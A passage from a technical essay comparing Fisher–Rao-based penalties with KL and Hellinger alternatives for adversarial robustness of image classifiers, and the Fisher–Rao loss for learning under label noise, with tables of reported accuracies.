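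A penalty four times as strong should also reduce clean accuracy. When Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) raised β from 2 to 6 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, clean accuracy fell by 2.1 points, while robust accuracy stayed within 0.6 points. Yet FIRE matched TRADES on clean accuracy. Either the penalty's different shape offsets its extra strength, or the code scales the penalties differently from the formulas.

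Picot and colleagues ran a test that helps separate the effect of the penalty's geometry from that of its strength. They replaced d² with the squared Hellinger distance, which is also bounded. It is a quarter of d² for small changes and about a fifth at the largest possible change, so after rescaling the two penalties never differ by more than 23%. On CIFAR-10, the Hellinger penalty gave 85.96% clean accuracy and 50.52% robust accuracy. These results are almost exactly the same as those of TRADES, and the robust accuracy is 0.9 points lower than FIRE's.

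Such a small difference in shape seems unlikely to account for 0.9 points. If the Hellinger runs kept the weight at 12, their penalty was a quarter as strong as FIRE's and, for small changes, as strong as TRADES's. FIRE's advantage over both would then come mostly from its stronger penalty.

The fairest comparison is a sweep over penalty weights from 0 to 50 on a smaller network, because it doesn't depend on choosing one weight for each method. Where clean accuracy was above 80%, FIRE gave up to one point more clean accuracy than KL at the same robust accuracy. Below 80%, the two behaved alike. KL reached the highest robust accuracy, 44.21% against 43.57% for FIRE, but with 2.5 points less clean accuracy. Each setting had only two runs. I read this as modest evidence that FIRE gives a better trade-off, by one point at most, but it can't show whether the metric or the bound is responsible.

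### What produced the progress since then

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in six years, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023). Wu and colleagues have since reached 74.97%, with 95.76% clean accuracy, using a vision transformer and the KL penalty of TRADES at β = 3. The highest figure on RobustBench that has held up under stronger attacks is 73.71%, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which trained a very large network on 300 million synthetic images with the same penalty at β = 5. RobustBench's list for this attack does not include FIRE.

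The next table compares changes to the penalty with changes to the data and the network. The first row comes from Picot and colleagues and the last from Wu and colleagues. The rows between them come from Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*.

| Change | Robust accuracy before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL to squared Fisher–Rao distance | 50.5% | 51.5% |
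| KL to a modified KL, no synthetic images | 55.3% | 57.2% |
| KL to the same modified KL, 20 million synthetic images | 67.3% | 67.8% |
| 1 million to 20 million synthetic images, and three times as many epochs | 64.0% | 67.3% |
| Larger network, and 50 million images instead of 20 million | 67.3% | 70.7% |
| Larger vision transformer, trained for five times as many epochs | 71.3% | 75.0% |

The benefit of changing the penalty shrank from 1.9 points to 0.4 with plenty of data. A better penalty may mainly limit overfitting to a small training set. If so, FIRE's one-point gain, measured on the original 50,000 images, might also shrink with more data. In Picot and colleagues' runs with 500,000 extra photographs, FIRE scored 59.97% and the method whose training protocol they followed scored 59.69%, a difference about the size of the spread between runs.

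Huang and colleagues also tested models on a kind of attack not used in training, which limits the total squared change to the image instead of the change to each colour value. The modified KL penalty lowered accuracy against this attack, from 62.3% to 61.9% without synthetic images and from 70.3% to 69.6% with them. A gain in robust accuracy can therefore be specific to the attack used in training. Huang and colleagues' own method, which trains the classifier to imitate an image generator's internal features, improved accuracy against both attacks.

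Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate that robust accuracy will level off near 90% as scale increases. They estimate that people also score about 90% on the altered images, because some of the images no longer look like their labels. Reaching that accuracy with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.

Robustness also still reduces clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's models, the newest of which date from 2024, with ordinary classifiers. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 5.9 points lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary one. For the 96 models that Bunzel could match to an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points.

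### Penalising the Fisher matrix of the input

FIRE needs an attack at every training step, which multiplies the computation. A cheaper idea is to treat the input, instead of the weights, as the parameter of the predicted distribution. The Fisher matrix with respect to the input x is

G(x) = E[ ∇ₓ log p(y|x) · ∇ₓ log p(y|x)ᵀ ]

with labels y drawn from the model. For a small change δ to the input, the prediction moves by a squared Fisher–Rao distance of about δᵀGδ. A penalty on the trace or the largest eigenvalue of G would therefore make predictions less sensitive to every small change, without running an attack.

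For a logistic unit with weights θ and output probability p, G is p(1 − p)θθᵀ. Picot and colleagues calculate the largest Fisher–Rao distance by which an attack can move the output. If the attack is limited in Euclidean length, this distance is, to first order, √(p(1 − p)) times the attack's maximum length times the length of θ. The penalty is thus a kind of weight decay that acts mostly on uncertain inputs.

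This weighting is also the penalty's weakness, because G almost vanishes when the model is confident. For a unit with a single weight of 20 and an input of 0.5, the log-odds are 10 and the predicted probability is 99.995%. An attack that lowers the input by 0.5 reduces the probability to 50%, a Fisher–Rao distance of 1.56, but the approximation from G gives only 0.07. A network could make the penalty small just by becoming overconfident, the same loophole that affected the Fisher–Rao norm.

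Picot and colleagues prove that the Fisher–Rao distance is at most half the change in the log-odds. For this unit, that makes it at most half the attack's size times |θ|, the Euclidean length of θ. So the Euclidean penalty limits the true Fisher–Rao distance here, but the Fisher penalty doesn't.

Picot and colleagues use G to define their distance but do not penalise it directly. The closest results to a direct penalty on RobustBench come from methods that make the loss smoother around each input, without Fisher weights. A penalty that keeps the loss close to linear reached 52.84% robust accuracy, about level with TRADES, and one on the loss's curvature reached 38.50% on a smaller network. A method that regularises the network's derivatives with respect to its input reached 0.26%, so smoothness close to the clean input may give no protection against a full-strength attack.

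### A bounded loss for wrong labels

Wrong labels put the error in the training target and leave the input intact. In linear models, the natural gradient's advantage with noisy labels came from which exact fit it reached. The proposal here instead changes the loss, so that training pushes the model less towards fitting wrong labels.

Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the label. If p falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, cross-entropy goes from 4.6 to 9.2, while half the squared Fisher–Rao distance between the prediction and the label goes from 4.33 to 4.87. Miyamoto, Meneghetti and Costa (2022), in *The Fisher–Rao Loss for Learning under Label Noise*, use a quarter of the squared distance, (arccos √p)², which matches cross-entropy when the prediction is nearly right. (The usual factor of a half doesn't apply, because a label gives every other class a probability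 of exactly zero.)

The table shows the two losses and how strongly each raises the score of the labelled class. It also shows the strength of this effect for the squared Hellinger distance.

| p | Cross-entropy | Fisher–Rao loss | Pull, cross-entropy | Pull, Fisher–Rao | Pull, Hellinger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 2.16 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
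| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 2.44 | 1.00 | 0.016 | 0.010 |

If a model has correctly learned that a picture shows a cat, but the label says "truck", cross-entropy pushes the model towards "truck" at full strength, while the Fisher–Rao loss has almost no effect. The Fisher–Rao loss would have just as little effect if the label were correct and the model were confidently wrong, so the model also learns more slowly from real mistakes.

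Miyamoto and colleagues also prove a guarantee for uniform noise, where a label is equally likely to change to any other class. The expected loss is then a multiple of the clean loss plus a multiple of the loss summed over all labels. If that sum is the same for every prediction, noise doesn't change which model is best. Mean absolute error, 1 − p, has this property but trains slowly. With ten classes, the sum for the Fisher–Rao loss lies between 15.6 and 22.2, while the sum for cross-entropy has no upper limit.

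This narrow range limits the harm from wrong labels. With ten classes and half the labels wrong, the model with the lowest loss on the noisy data has a clean loss at most 0.83 above the lowest possible. This guarantee is loose, because assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a loss of 1.56.

The experiments tested the losses on small networks, using an artificial ten-class dataset and MNIST, with the learning rate tuned separately for each loss. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test data, in percent.

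| Data and share of wrong labels | Squared error | Cross-entropy | Fisher–Rao | Hellinger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial, none | 88.4 | 90.2 | 89.6 | 89.4 |
| Artificial, 30% | 74.4 | 73.7 | 77.8 | 78.4 |
| Artificial, 50% | 64.1 | 60.8 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| MNIST, none | 98.41 | 98.50 | 98.32 | 98.33 |
| MNIST, 30% | 98.40 | 98.14 | 98.44 | 98.53 |
| MNIST, 50% | 97.93 | 97.69 | 98.34 | 98.40 |

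With half the labels wrong, the Fisher–Rao loss outperformed cross-entropy by 6.6 points on the artificial data, several times the spread between runs, and by 0.65 points on MNIST. With clean labels, it did worse than cross-entropy by 0.6 points on the artificial data and 0.2 points on MNIST.

The Hellinger loss scored slightly higher than the Fisher–Rao loss in all four noisy tests, so the benefit doesn't come from using the exact Fisher–Rao distance. The Fisher metric doesn't distinguish the losses either, since cross-entropy, mean absolute error, Hellinger and Fisher–Rao all agree when the prediction is nearly right. They differ only for badly wrong predictions, where Chentsov's theorem leaves the choice of loss open. There, the difference is how quickly an example's influence on training fades as the prediction gets worse. Squared error, which is also bounded, beat cross-entropy in every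 noisy test too, though by less.

The family of losses (1 − p^(1−q))/(1 − q) includes mean absolute error at q = 0, Hellinger at q = ½ and cross-entropy in the limit as q approaches 1. Someone who expects wrong labels could tune q to the amount of noise, but the Fisher–Rao loss has no such setting. Real labelling errors also tend to be between similar classes, such as a wolf labelled as a husky, and neither the guarantee nor the experiments cover that kind of noise.
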